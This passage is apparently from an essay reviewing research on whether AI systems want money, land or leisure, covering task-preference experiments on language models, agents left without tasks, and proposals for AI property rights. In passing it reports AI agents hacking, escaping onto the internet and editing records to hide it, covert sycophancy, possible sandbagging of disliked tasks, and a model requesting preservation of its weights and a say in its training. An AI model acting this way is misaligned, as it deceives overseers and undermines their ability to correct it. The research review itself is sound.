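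According to Heylighen, animals and language models cope because their many values direct their attention to what is relevant. A machine that cared only about making paperclips would lack this guidance. Broad instrumental goals would make the problem worse, because a machine trying to remove every obstacle to its factory would have to think about termites, rust, floods and software bugs. Replacing the wood with metal would stop the termites but increase the risk of rust.

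This does show that no planner can be perfect, so the theorem about optimal agents describes an ideal. But a planner can be very good without being perfect, as Deep Blue was when it beat Kasparov without examining every possible game. An agent can also use rules of thumb. "Get some money, because it will probably come in useful" is a good one, because it saves people from listing everything they might one day need to buy. A mind with limited computing power would have more use for such a rule than one that could foresee all its expenses.

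Heylighen also thinks language models choose intermediate steps because they are plausible given human writing, rather than because they maximize anything. A model planning a paperclip factory would not propose human flesh as a raw material, since nothing in ordinary business writing suggests it. But raising money and finding premises are among the most plausible steps in any business plan. If Heylighen is right, a model might still seek land and money for a project, but in ordinary amounts and by ordinary means.

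### Wanting enough

For some goals, extra money is worth nothing. Suppose the AI clerk has to mail 500 letters, the postage is $1 each, and it has no other goal. Then:

letters mailed = the smaller of 500 and the number of dollars it has

With $300, the clerk can mail 300 of its 500 letters, so it has a strong reason to want $200 more. Once it has that, it can mail them all, and having $5,000 would not help it mail any more.

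Bostrom points out that even a limited goal can lead to unlimited demands. An agent that wanted to make exactly 32 paperclips could never be completely certain it had succeeded, so it might keep gathering resources to check. Suppose there is an 8% chance that a clerk has missed a letter, and each check costs $10 and halves that chance. The chance falls to 4%, then 2%, then 1%, but never reaches zero, so a clerk that saw no drawback to checking would never stop.

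But Bostrom's example works only if checking has no cost that matters to the agent. Suppose the clerk minded spending $10 on a check as much as it minded a 1.5-point increase in the chance of a missing letter. It would check twice, because the first check reduces that chance by 4 points and the second by 2, while a third would reduce it by only 1. The clerk would therefore want $520 in total.

A task can also have a clear end and still require an unknown amount of resources. Turner and colleagues recall Minsky's example of an agent whose task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical statement related to prime numbers. The clerk can stop at $520 because it knows the price of postage, but this agent can't know in advance how much computing power the proof will take, so it might turn the whole planet into computers.

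Many people's desire for wealth has no such stopping point. Bostrom notes that people usually seek far more than they need to live, and attributes much of this to social motives such as status, friends and influence. Status depends partly on having more than others, so a sum that seems like plenty can stop being enough when the neighbors get richer. But the clerk with letters to mail would still want $520 no matter how much the clerk at the next desk had.

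An artificial mind could still want unlimited wealth if its goal had no limit. An artificial clerk trying to mail as many letters as possible would always have a use for more money. If an employer told it to maximize profit, it might pursue money as persistently as any human tycoon, but without planning to retire and enjoy it.

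## Choice experiments on language models

Whether an AI clerk would find money useful depends on what else it wants. Researchers try to find out what language models want by making them choose between two options, usually tasks. The results provide more evidence about boredom and leisure than about land and money.

### Avoiding tedious work

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten providers, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, who proposed the algorithmic corporation, supervised the work. In all three of the paper's choice experiments, the model named its choice and then had to start on the chosen task, so the choices were revealed preferences.

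In the first experiment, each model chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. The sizes usually ranged from 5 or 10 items to 80 or 160. Three of the tasks were tedious: converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms.

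Some models might simply like giving short answers, so the researchers used the creative tasks as a comparison. They estimated how often each model would choose the shorter version at different lengths of output, and averaged the results for each kind of task. The tedium gap is then:

gap = chance of choosing the shorter tedious task − chance of choosing the shorter creative task

If a clerk chose the shorter version of 80% of tedious tasks and 50% of creative ones, the gap would be 30 percentage points.

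The models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and the gap was larger in more capable models. The gap's correlation with a general index of ability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reasoned before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never did, though the second figure could be chance in a group that small. Wang and colleagues find the overall pattern surprising, because developers train models to be helpful and many customers want to give them tedious work.

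Tedium may not be the whole explanation, because the tedious tasks all had right answers, unlike the creative ones. The instructions also told the models not to show their working. If a model gets 99% of Roman numerals right, it has a 45% chance of a perfect list of 80 but only a 20% chance of a perfect list of 160. A model that tends to avoid mistakes would therefore choose the shorter list even if tedium had no effect on its choice. However, more capable models had larger gaps, even though they presumably make fewer mistakes. Kool and Botvinick addressed a similar concern by checking whether people who had done badly during practice chose more leisure, and the same check would be useful here.

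The models also chose before they started work, whereas people usually become bored as a task goes on. The experiment shows that many models would rather not begin a long, dull list, but testing whether they get bored would require offering them a change halfway through. If boredom depends on the value of learning, as some theories of human boredom hold, a model whose weights stay fixed while it works has little reason to be bored by either list. Imitation of people who find such work dull seems at least as likely as boredom to explain the models' choices.

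### Questions called "leisure"

In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions that people had asked on Quora and sorted them into nine types, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. They then added 20 "leisure" questions. For these, they let the models write essays on any topic, then had Llama 3.3 70B read the essays and write casual questions that would prompt similar answers. For example, an essay about the complexity of fungi led to a question about what was so special about fungi.

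Each type of question received an Elo score. If one type scores d points more than another, the chance that a model chooses it is:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Leisure questions scored highest with nearly every model, often by hundreds of points. Requests to explain a concept came second and troubleshooting third. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgments scored low with all 20 models. The highest- and lowest-scoring types were typically more than 600 points apart, so a model would choose the higher-scoring one about 97% of the time.

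"Leisure" is a misleading name for this preference, because answering a question about fungi is still work done for a user. The models had to choose one question or the other, so the experiment could show which subjects they preferred but not whether they wanted time off.

The researchers also designed the leisure questions to prompt what the models already tended to write. The two measures do agree, since models chose to answer questions on the same kinds of subject that they wrote about freely. But the language model Llama wrote all the leisure questions and people wrote all the others, so the style of the questions may have affected the models' choices. The researchers did tell Llama to imitate the messy way people write on Quora. The fungi question is also a request to explain a concept, which was the most popular type of real question.

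### Essays and free time

Each of the 20 models wrote 20 essays on subjects it chose. In another check, Llama labeled 84% of them "contemplative". The most common subjects were memory and attention. Others included silence, stillness and aimlessness, though an essay about stillness takes as much work as any other. Wang and colleagues describe the models as having free time in this part of the study, but the prompt they print is only an invitation to write about anything the model wants, so the task was closer to a school assignment with a free choice of subject than to free time.

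In a separate test of free time, the researchers gave each model a computer terminal, web search and a way to end the session, and told it to do whatever it liked for up to ten turns. The models had written similar essays, but they used the free time differently. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Some of the weakest models got confused by the tools and quit early.

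More capable models did more with their free time. Ability correlated with how many times a model used its tools (0.65) and how many subjects it explored (0.56). Stronger models were also more likely to use all their turns, although they could have stopped at any time. They tended to write longer free essays, but their answers to the Quora questions were no longer than those of weaker models.

This is leisure in the sense of freely chosen activity, and it is no evidence that the models want to rest. It may not even be strong evidence that they want free activity, because they did not have to give up anything to get it. Developers also train an assistant to respond to every message, so an invitation to do whatever it likes may work as another request for output.

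### Unwelcome answers and unpopular jobs

Wang and colleagues also compared 514 questions on 15 features, such as writing quality. Models preferred well-written questions and ones from people in distress. They avoided obscene questions and ones whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Having an unwelcome answer lowered a question's score by 310 points, so a model would choose it over an otherwise similar question with a harmless answer only about 14% of the time.

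The researchers call this covert sycophancy because the model avoids telling an unwelcome truth by answering someone else, rather than by flattering the person who asked. Many people also dislike giving bad news. The exact figures are uncertain because the models partly disagreed about which questions had which features.

The third experiment used 180 realistic work assignments from nine sectors of the economy. Professional, scientific and technical work was the most popular. Real estate was the least popular, and retail and finance also had negative scores. These results have little to do with wanting land or money, since a model could dislike real estate work and still want to own land. The models also agreed less about jobs than about questions, with a typical correlation between two models' rankings of 0.53 for sectors and 0.79 for types of question.

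Wang and colleagues did not give people the same choices, which might have shown whether models dislike alphabetizing more than people do, or for different reasons. They also had no access to base models, which have been through pre-training but not post-training. If a base model also preferred short lists when the work was dull, the preference would probably come from human writing. Otherwise, post-training would be the more likely source, even if nobody intended that effect.

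### Consistent choices

A model's choice between two options is better evidence of a preference if its other choices are consistent with it. Suppose a clerk chooses sorting over filing, filing over typing, and typing over sorting. These choices form a circle, so no ranking of the three tasks fits them. A clerk who chose by tossing a coin would produce such a circle in a quarter of all sets of three tasks, on average.

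According to Wang and colleagues, Mazeika and others (2025) found that more capable models have stronger and more consistent preferences. Mazeika's team asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. A kayak is at least a possession, but these were stated preferences, and a model that chose the kayak would not have received it.

The newer study found the same pattern when models chose between questions that they then had to answer. More capable models tended to make fewer circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A (correlation −0.67). The evidence from the work assignments is weaker because some models mostly chose whichever option came first. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, favored the first assignment by odds of about 257 to 1. When the researchers left out the models that most strongly favored one position,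 the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues mention several other studies that give reason for caution:

- Yamin and others (2026) compared models' stated and revealed preferences and found only moderate consistency.
- Huang and others (2026) found that different models state nearly identical values but often don't act on them.
- Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to make models work better by using their preferences as incentives, with no reliable effect.
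- Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had models play a game for points in which earning the maximum brought a penalty, such as being shut down. The game can test whether a model will trade points for survival, but Wang and colleagues count the results as stated preferences.

A model's preferences matter more if they affect work that it did not choose. Citing Slama and others (2026), Wang and colleagues warn that a model might steer a conversation toward tasks it likes, or put less effort into tasks it dislikes. An employer could notice these effects even without ever letting the model choose its work.

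### Difficult tasks and dull ones

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a similar test on several Claude models. Anthropic showed each model pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600, most of them based on real requests to Claude, and asked it to complete the one it preferred. Another model then rated every task for qualities such as difficulty and harmlessness.

The models most strongly avoided harmful tasks, such as helping someone sabotage a coworker. Mythos Preview's choices correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of the other Claude models tested. Anthropic interprets this as a preference for substantial tasks over trivial ones, because the difficult tasks were usually also more complex and more novel. For example, Mythos Preview liked inventing new languages, but liked the task much less when it only had to produce a simple vocabulary list. It liked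 inventing new kinds of music or mathematics just as much, so its preference doesn't seem to have been specific to languages.

Mythos Preview was also the only model that significantly preferred tasks with more agency, some of which let it explore a topic it chose. This is better evidence of a taste for freely chosen activity than the leisure questions are, because the freedom was part of the task. The older Claude models showed no such preference, so not every language model has it.

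The tasks Mythos Preview liked were often different from the ones it thought most helpful. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.48, while most other changes to the wording of the question gave correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. In one case, it chose designing an art experience about how an animal senses the world over designing a cheap water filter. It called the art "genuinely captivating", although it considered the filter more useful. A model that only wanted to help would presumably have chosen the filter.

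Anthropic also used probes to measure how strongly the models represented various emotions before they began a task. Before tasks Mythos Preview preferred, activity linked to "awestruck" tended to be higher and activity linked to "indifferent" lower. Across the four models measured, preferred tasks were associated with signs of excitement but not reliably with signs of pleasure. On the pleasure theory of desire, this is weak evidence that the models want to do these tasks. The probes respond to any character's emotions, including a user's, and Anthropic doesn't treat them as evidence about what a model feels.

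### Saying and doing

Eleos AI Research, an outside organization, tested two earlier versions of Mythos Preview for Anthropic. Its findings, as Anthropic reports them, are a reason not to rely on what models say they prefer. Mythos Preview was fairly consistent in its stated preferences, but among harmless tasks, these only weakly predicted which ones it would do. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, yet it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones.

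This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview preferred difficult tasks. The two groups tested different versions of the model and probably used different tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement. It's also possible that Anthropic's test measured something closer to a stated preference. Most of the prompts asked the model to complete the task it chose, but Anthropic says it took the model's responses "at face value".

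Eleos also tested whether Mythos Preview would work when it had permission not to. One version had said that it was reluctant to write cheerful corporate language. It wrote this without protest when asked, but often declined if told that the user didn't care whether the work got done. It did not decline other mundane tasks under the same condition. Of the experiments described here, this comes closest to offering a model leisure. The model seems to have disliked one kind of writing without wanting leisure in general.

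### The changes Claude asks for

Anthropic also had another Claude model interview Mythos Preview about 50 times on each of 17 aspects of its situation. After every interview, Mythos Preview could suggest an improvement. The most common suggestions included better memory of users, a way to end abusive conversations, a say in its own training, and the preservation of its weights (the numbers that training produces).

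Pay, property and rest don't appear in Anthropic's table of the results. This is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview doesn't want them, because Anthropic chose the topics and reported only views that came up in most interviews. But one topic was whether Mythos Preview minded a servile role, and it could naturally have asked for wages or time off there. It said that serving users was good and suggested no change. Developers train assistants to be helpful, so this answer isn't surprising.

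Some of Mythos Preview's requests match Bostrom's list of things that would help with almost any goal. Keeping its weights would help it survive, and its request for a say in future models was meant to keep them acting on its values. None of the requests was for resources, which are also on the list.

To find out how much these requests mattered to Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked whether it would rather have one granted or do something helpful, such as saving a user several hours. It chose the request 83% of the time. When the alternative was avoiding a minor harm, such as writing someone an insulting message, it chose the request 12% of the time. These were stated preferences, since the choice had no consequences.

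The answers also depended on how Anthropic asked the question. The table shows how often each model chose its own request over being slightly helpful.

| Model | Plain question | Question from Anthropic's welfare team | With a note that training may make models undervalue their welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

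Anthropic gives the figure for Mythos Preview and the welfare team as 83% in one paragraph. In another, it gives 91% for the welfare team and 83% for the note, almost certainly swapping the two figures. Anthropic says in that second paragraph that the three models rank in the same order however the question is put, but a figure of 83% for the note would put Mythos Preview behind Opus 4.6.

Mentioning the welfare team raised the figure for Mythos Preview by 24 percentage points. The model may have been saying what the team seemed to want to hear, or it may have felt freer to ask. Either way, a single percentage doesn't measure how much the model cares about its own interests.

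The option closest to quitting work was the ability to end a conversation. On average, the five models compared chose it over being slightly helpful only 23% of the time, the lowest rate for any request. They chose the ability to form lasting relationships 88% of the time.

Anthropic has released several more capable models since then. *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, a commentary on one of them, has sections on task preferences and trade-offs. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* in November that the welfare assessment of Anthropic's newest model contained "few surprises", so the general picture has probably not changed much, though individual preferences may have.

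### Four rooms and some useless coins

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let three older Claude models move around a simulated building. They first asked each model what it would like to talk about, then filled four rooms with letters for it to answer. One room had letters on its favorite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. Each model toured all four rooms before choosing where to go.

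In some sessions, the rooms were free. In others, once the model had read four letters, it had to pay to enter a room: 20 coins for its favorite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks and 2 for criticism. It received 200 coins to spend. In a third set of sessions, the model earned coins for entering, at reversed rates, with 2 coins for its favorite topics and 20 for criticism. The table shows the average number of letters that two of the models read in each room.

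| Model and condition | Favorite topics | Coding | Repetitive tasks | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, free rooms | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Opus 4, pays to enter | 6.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Opus 4, earns coins | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4, free rooms | 9.8 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 4, pays to enter | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Sonnet 4, earns coins | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

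When the rooms were free, both models read the most letters on the topics they had said they liked, so their stated preferences predicted their choices. The third model, Sonnet 3.7, divided its time almost equally between the rooms. None of the models particularly avoided repetitive tasks when the rooms were free, and Opus 4 read about as many letters on them as on coding or criticism. This doesn't fit well with a general dislike of tedium, though a short letter is less tedious than a list of 160 temperatures.

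Opus 4 also spent much of its time waiting between letters, and wrote in its diary of "a need to pause and integrate these experiences". This looks more like rest than anything the models did in Wang and colleagues' free-time sessions. But the program labeled the action "wait and reason" and asked for a diary entry every 30 seconds, so Opus 4 was writing about its thoughts while it waited. It could easily have learned from human writing that people pause to reflect after a difficult conversation.

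The coin results are relevant to whether models want money because the coins had no use in the sessions where models earned them. Entry was free, and there was nothing to buy. Even so, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 both read the most letters in the room that paid the most coins, which was full of criticism. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes by repeatedly entering and leaving that room. Sonnet 4 reached 1,162 in one session, long after it had stopped reading the letters there.

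Tagliabue and Dung's experiment comes close to testing whether language models would keep wanting tokens that buy nothing, which Chen and colleagues never tested with their capuchins. But it doesn't show that the models wanted coins for their own sake. Tagliabue and Dung never told the models what the coins were for, so a model could have expected them to become useful later. It could also have treated them as a score, since people who get coins in a game usually try to collect more. In a better test, the researchers would tell the models that the coins were worthless.

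Opus 4 responded less predictably to the coins. On average it still read slightly more letters on its favorite topics than critical ones, but in one session it kept entering the critical room for coins. In another, it wrote that it must "resist the temptation" to do this and spent most of the remaining time in the hallway. It also misjudged how many coins it had, sometimes acting as if it had run out.

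For the same reason, paying the entry price may not have been a real sacrifice. Paying ten times as much for a favorite topic shows a strong preference only if the model has some other use for the money. Kool and Botvinick could measure how much people would give up for an easier task because the participants wanted the candy. To run the same experiment on a language model, researchers would first need to find something it reliably wants.

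### Whether models have preferences of their own

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, writes in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AI systems "do not have innate preferences or underlying motivations". He believes they are hollow inside and only pursue goals that people set.

One of his arguments is that Anthropic's reasoning is circular. The company trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which raises the possibility that Claude's interests matter morally. In his view, when Claude expresses uncertainty about its moral status, it is only repeating what it learned. This is a good objection to relying on Claude's statements about itself. Eleos found that those statements closely followed the constitution, and when Anthropic traced Claude's expressions of uncertainty back to its training data, it often found material about that uncertainty. Mythos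 Preview itself raised the problem in 83% of its interviews.

The argument works less well against the choices between tasks. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers, and most of the models had no connection with Claude's constitution. Probably nobody deliberately trained them to avoid long lists of Roman numerals. The researchers call such preferences emergent, meaning that the aims of training don't obviously explain them. But the models may still have copied these preferences from human writing.

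Suleyman also argues that language models lack the biological basis for preferences because they have no drive to survive or to keep themselves stable. This version of the argument from self-maintenance is more relevant to whether anything matters to a model than to what it chooses. Wang and colleagues use "preference" only to mean a stable tendency to choose one task over another, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

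Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "innate" means. If it means present before any training, language models have no innate preferences, because training produces all their behavior. The experiments suggest that models do have several preferences that the developer didn't choose and the user didn't request, which would count as innate under a looser definition. Gilg and colleagues' work on personas suggests that some of these may belong to the assistant character and change when the model plays someone else.

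Whether AI systems share human motives may matter less for predicting what they do, as an example from Suleyman shows. He describes about 1,200 AI agents told only to get the best possible score on a test. They coordinated a hacking attack to find information that would help, broke out onto the internet and edited their records to hide what they had done. People had given them their goal, and they didn't need an innate liking for information or secrecy to pursue both.

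## What language models do with free time, money and offers of payment

Researchers have left language models without instructions, asked them to choose investments and promised them rewards for good work. They wanted to find out how a model would spend time with no task and whether it would work harder for a bonus, which an experiment that has it pick one of two tasks can't show.

### Ten cycles without a task

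Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each could save notes to a memory and send messages to a human operator. Whenever a model finished a response, a program started it again and gave it that response as a private note to itself. Szeider ran each model three times, for ten of these cycles each time. The 18 runs followed three patterns:

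- In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent using OpenAI's o3 studied how ants find food and invented an algorithm in which they also mark bad routes with a warning scent. It then wrote a program to test the algorithm and found four bugs by reasoning through the code.
- In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes about itself.
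- In the other seven runs, the agent philosophized about its own nature. One using Claude Opus 4.1 started with the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank.

No agent asked for more abilities, complained about its tools or tried to keep running after the session. If instrumental convergence applied to these agents, we might expect some of them to have done so. The o3 agent had a specific reason to ask for more abilities, since it couldn't run the program it had written. But ten cycles is a short time, and models may have learned in training to make do with the tools they have.

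The agents explored partly because they were instructed to. Their prompt stated that each was "designed for continuous exploration" and "must proactively choose what to explore". They also could not take the time off, because the program always restarted them, whereas models in the free-time sessions run by Wang and colleagues could stop early. The operator may have influenced the agents too. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free to follow its interests, and the agent then chose emergence as its first subject.

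However, the prompt can't explain the differences between models, because they all received the same one. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, all three with Opus 4.1 produced philosophy, and Grok 4 did something different each time. Szeider thinks these tendencies probably come from training. A model trained heavily on completing tasks may invent a task when it has none.

Szeider also asked the models to rate their own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). In some cases, a different model took over the conversation before the rating and answered as if the history were its own. Grok 4 gave itself a 1 after its own runs but an average of 9.3 after taking over Claude Sonnet 4's. A model's account of its inner life after free time therefore seems to depend heavily on the conversation it is given.

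### Games and rest on an island

The agents that Cloos and colleagues left on a simulated island for 30 hours did many things that looked like play. One built a monument, put eight blocks around it and tried to hop all the way around on the blocks without touching the ground. Another made figures on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions, including an anchor and a sailboat to go with it. A third announced a marathon of 50 juggling catches, then worked out that the catches had been too quick for the block to have left its hands. It canceled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

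Nobody had asked the agents to do any of this, and the program reset the island every hour, so nothing they built could be of lasting use. This is better evidence of leisure, meaning freely chosen activity, than a preference for questions about fungi is.

Some agents also did nothing for a while. After laying out a spiral galaxy in blocks, one wrote "Resting on the edge of my galaxy," then replied with a single period to each of the next few prompts to continue. There is no reason to think the agent was tired. It had finished a project but still had to reply to each prompt, and a period is about the shortest reply possible. It could have learned from human stories to describe such a pause as a rest.

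The file describing the agents as curious and easily bored explains some of this behavior, but weaker models given the same file played much less. An AI judge scored the transcripts for features of play such as invented rules and make-believe, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku may just have been worse at inventing games, so this doesn't show that Opus wanted to play more.

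Differences in ability also make it hard to tell what individual agents preferred. The agent that made all the figures was the only one of the 13 that never recorded how to jump onto the island's raised platforms. It may have stayed on the ground because it didn't know how to reach them. The runs also can't show whether an agent would want land, because each agent was alone on the island and had no rival to keep out.

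### When Claude talks to Claude

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that when two Claude models talked to each other, they tended to drift into what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025) quotes an example in which rows of spiral symbols surround lines such as "All gratitude in one spiral". According to Rodriguez, who interviewed Anthropic's welfare researcher Kyle Fish, the models immediately began discussing their own consciousness and grew more and more euphoric, until they seemed to be meditating.

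The pattern also appeared when Claude had been given work to do, so it may not show how Claude likes to spend its free time. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten quoted Anthropic's finding that models entered the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of tests that gave them a particular task or role, even a harmful one.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* offers an explanation that doesn't require Claude to want bliss. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the resulting character is "kind of a hippie", with a slight bias toward talking about consciousness. When two copies talk, each builds on what the other said, so the bias grows. If consciousness took up 1% of the first reply, and each reply gave it 10% more space than the last, it would take up about 10% of the 25th reply and all of the 50th.

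*‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* discusses another possibility, that the models have stopped functioning normally. Identical copies might lose track of which is which, or fall back on spiritual language because it requires less memory of the conversation. The apparent bliss would then be a sign of confusion or distress.

*Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?* (Korpman, 2026) shows how much the result depends on the setting. When Anthropic repeated its test on later models, the behavior seemed to have largely disappeared. Korpman found it in only 5% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but in 98% of monologues by a single copy. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar increase. The behavior was rare even in monologues by newer models (12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 3.5% for Opus 4.8), but other kinds of monologue, including one that offered the model a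 menu of topics, could still bring it back.

A slight bias could also grow in a monologue, because the model still reads what it has written. But this doesn't explain why two copies of Opus 4.5 so rarely reached the same state. Later training may have changed how Claude talks to a partner without changing what it writes alone. Neither 5% nor 98% measures how much Opus 4.5 likes spiritual conversation in general.

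Small details of the setup may also affect the results. A reader of *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a LessWrong post about similar conversations, noticed that copies of Opus 4.5 seemed to treat each other as AIs from the start, and asked whether the experimenters had really used the plain prompt they described.

### Other people's money

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied how twelve models choose between investments. Each prompt described two portfolios by their expected return and their risk, meaning how widely the return was likely to vary. The model had to answer immediately with a single letter. From many such choices, Buchanan and Foster estimated how strongly each model avoided risk, using this formula:

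score = return − β × (return² + risk²)

A model with a higher β gives up more return to avoid risk. All twelve models had a positive β, so all were risk-averse, but the highest β was nearly four times the lowest. Suppose a safe portfolio has a return of 6% and a risk of 10%, and a bold one has a return of 10% and a risk of 30%. The table shows the scores they would get under some of the estimated values of β.

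| Model and wording | β | Safe portfolio | Bold portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B), standard wording | 0.0031 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Ministral 3 (8B), standard wording | 0.0114 | 4.5 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), standard wording | 0.0091 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), compact wording | 0.00015 | 6.0 | 9.9 |

The last two rows both show Llama. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same information more compactly, Llama's risk aversion almost vanished, and its estimated preference between these portfolios reversed. They tested rewording on seven models. All remained risk-averse, but their risk aversion changed a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others, such as Qwen 3 (8B).

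The order of the options also affected the models' choices. When both portfolios were identical, most models strongly favored one because of its position. When the two were different but about equally good, the seven models chose by position 42% of the time. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Despite these effects, when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, the models chose it every time.

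Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama toward two chosen levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045. On new choices, it showed levels of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Training can therefore change a model's risk aversion, at least for choices of this kind.

These results are about managing money, which is different from wanting it. The prompt referred to "your annual financial portfolio", but the models received none of the returns, and Buchanan and Foster treat each model as choosing on behalf of an owner who hasn't said how much risk to take. A human accountant can invest a client's savings cautiously without wanting to keep them. Similarly, a model could prefer higher returns for its employer because it has learned what a good investment looks like. To find out whether a model wanted money for itself, researchers would have to let it keep some and see what it would give up to get more.

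### Prizes that don't improve the work

If a model prefers one outcome to another, it might work harder to bring about the one it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first asked each model to choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different government policies. Each model chose consistently enough that a ranking based on some of its choices predicted about 94% of the others.

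Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Every model did each task twice, once for an outcome near the top of its own ranking and once for one near the bottom. Three AI judges compared the results without being told which was which.

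The prize made almost no difference, but other changes to the prompt had an effect. The table leaves out ties. The last column counts the combinations of model and task, out of 28, in which the first version was reliably better.

| Versions compared | First version won | Reliably better |
|---|---|---|
| A strong appeal to do well, or no appeal | 76.8% | 25 |
| "You are a world-class" writer, or "a skilled" one | 61.2% | 10 |
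| A preferred outcome as the prize, or a less preferred one | 51.2% | 0 |

A direct appeal improved the models' work, so they were evidently not doing their best already. The prize wasn't too small either, since even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with no prize. Letting the models reason before writing their essays also didn't help.

The models may have ignored the prizes because they didn't believe the sponsor's offer. But when the sponsor planned to fund something harmful, their work got worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons against work done for no prize. So a stated consequence could affect what they wrote. Their training not to help with harm could explain this, even if they didn't weigh the outcomes.

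The prizes were benefits to people or animals, so this was not a test of paying a model. A model might respond differently to money it could spend or to something else that affected it directly, such as keeping its weights. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most capable models. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that an employer could use a model's consistent stated preference as a wage. They mention earlier work in which users promised a model a tip for a correct answer. Even if promising a tip improves the answer, it may do so by signaling that the task is important, as the appeal to do well may.

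### Money to give away

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered Claude money to use as it wished. Huxiu's *禁止虐待Claude* (2026), a Chinese article about Anthropic's treatment of its models, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Claude had $4,000 donated to AI safety, animal welfare and the fight against global poverty.

Wanting money to give to charity doesn't depend on hunger, tiredness or any desire to own things. If Claude has a stable goal of reducing animal suffering, for example, it has a reason to want money as a means to that goal, just as a human donor does. But Huxiu points out that the causes Claude chose are also the main ones supported by the effective altruists around Anthropic, who try to do as much good as possible with their donations. Claude may have picked up its choice of charities from its developers or from the writing of people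 like them.

Even if Claude's goals are real, a list of charities doesn't show how much it cared about having the money, because a model with no interest in being paid could still name good causes when asked.

### Property and contracts

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that the law should let AI systems own property and make contracts, mainly to protect humans. They worry that powerful AI systems could have goals that conflict with ours, giving each side a reason to disable the other before the other attacks.

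The following numbers are invented, but they show how the argument works. A higher number is a better result.

| What happens | Result for humans | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side attacks | 3 | 3 |
| Only the AI attacks | 0 | 4 |
| Only humans attack | 4 | 0 |
| Both sides attack | 1 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking. It gets 4 instead of 3 if humans stay peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if they attack. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each, although both would have preferred peace.

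Suppose that peace would let the two sides trade, and that trade would be worth another 2 to each. Peace would then give each side 5, which is more than the 4 it could get by attacking. An AI that expected humans to keep the peace would have a reason to keep it too, so peace could last if each side trusted the other. The danger remains, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

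Trade on this scale requires contracts, because one side usually has to deliver before the other pays. An AI clerk that had done a month's work would need some way to make its employer pay. It would also need property rights, because a salary is worth little if the employer can take it back the next day. Salib and Goldstein think a legal ban on mistreating AI systems would do less to keep the peace than these rights would. Humans would have less reason to obey a ban that benefits only the AI than to continue trade that benefits both sides.

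Like the algorithmic corporation, this arrangement works only if the AI has goals that money can advance, though the AI doesn't need feelings. However, some systems may have no such goals, so a contract that offered them money would give them no reason to do anything. This may be true of models like those that Zhou and Ackerman tested, which wrote no better when offered an outcome they had said they preferred.

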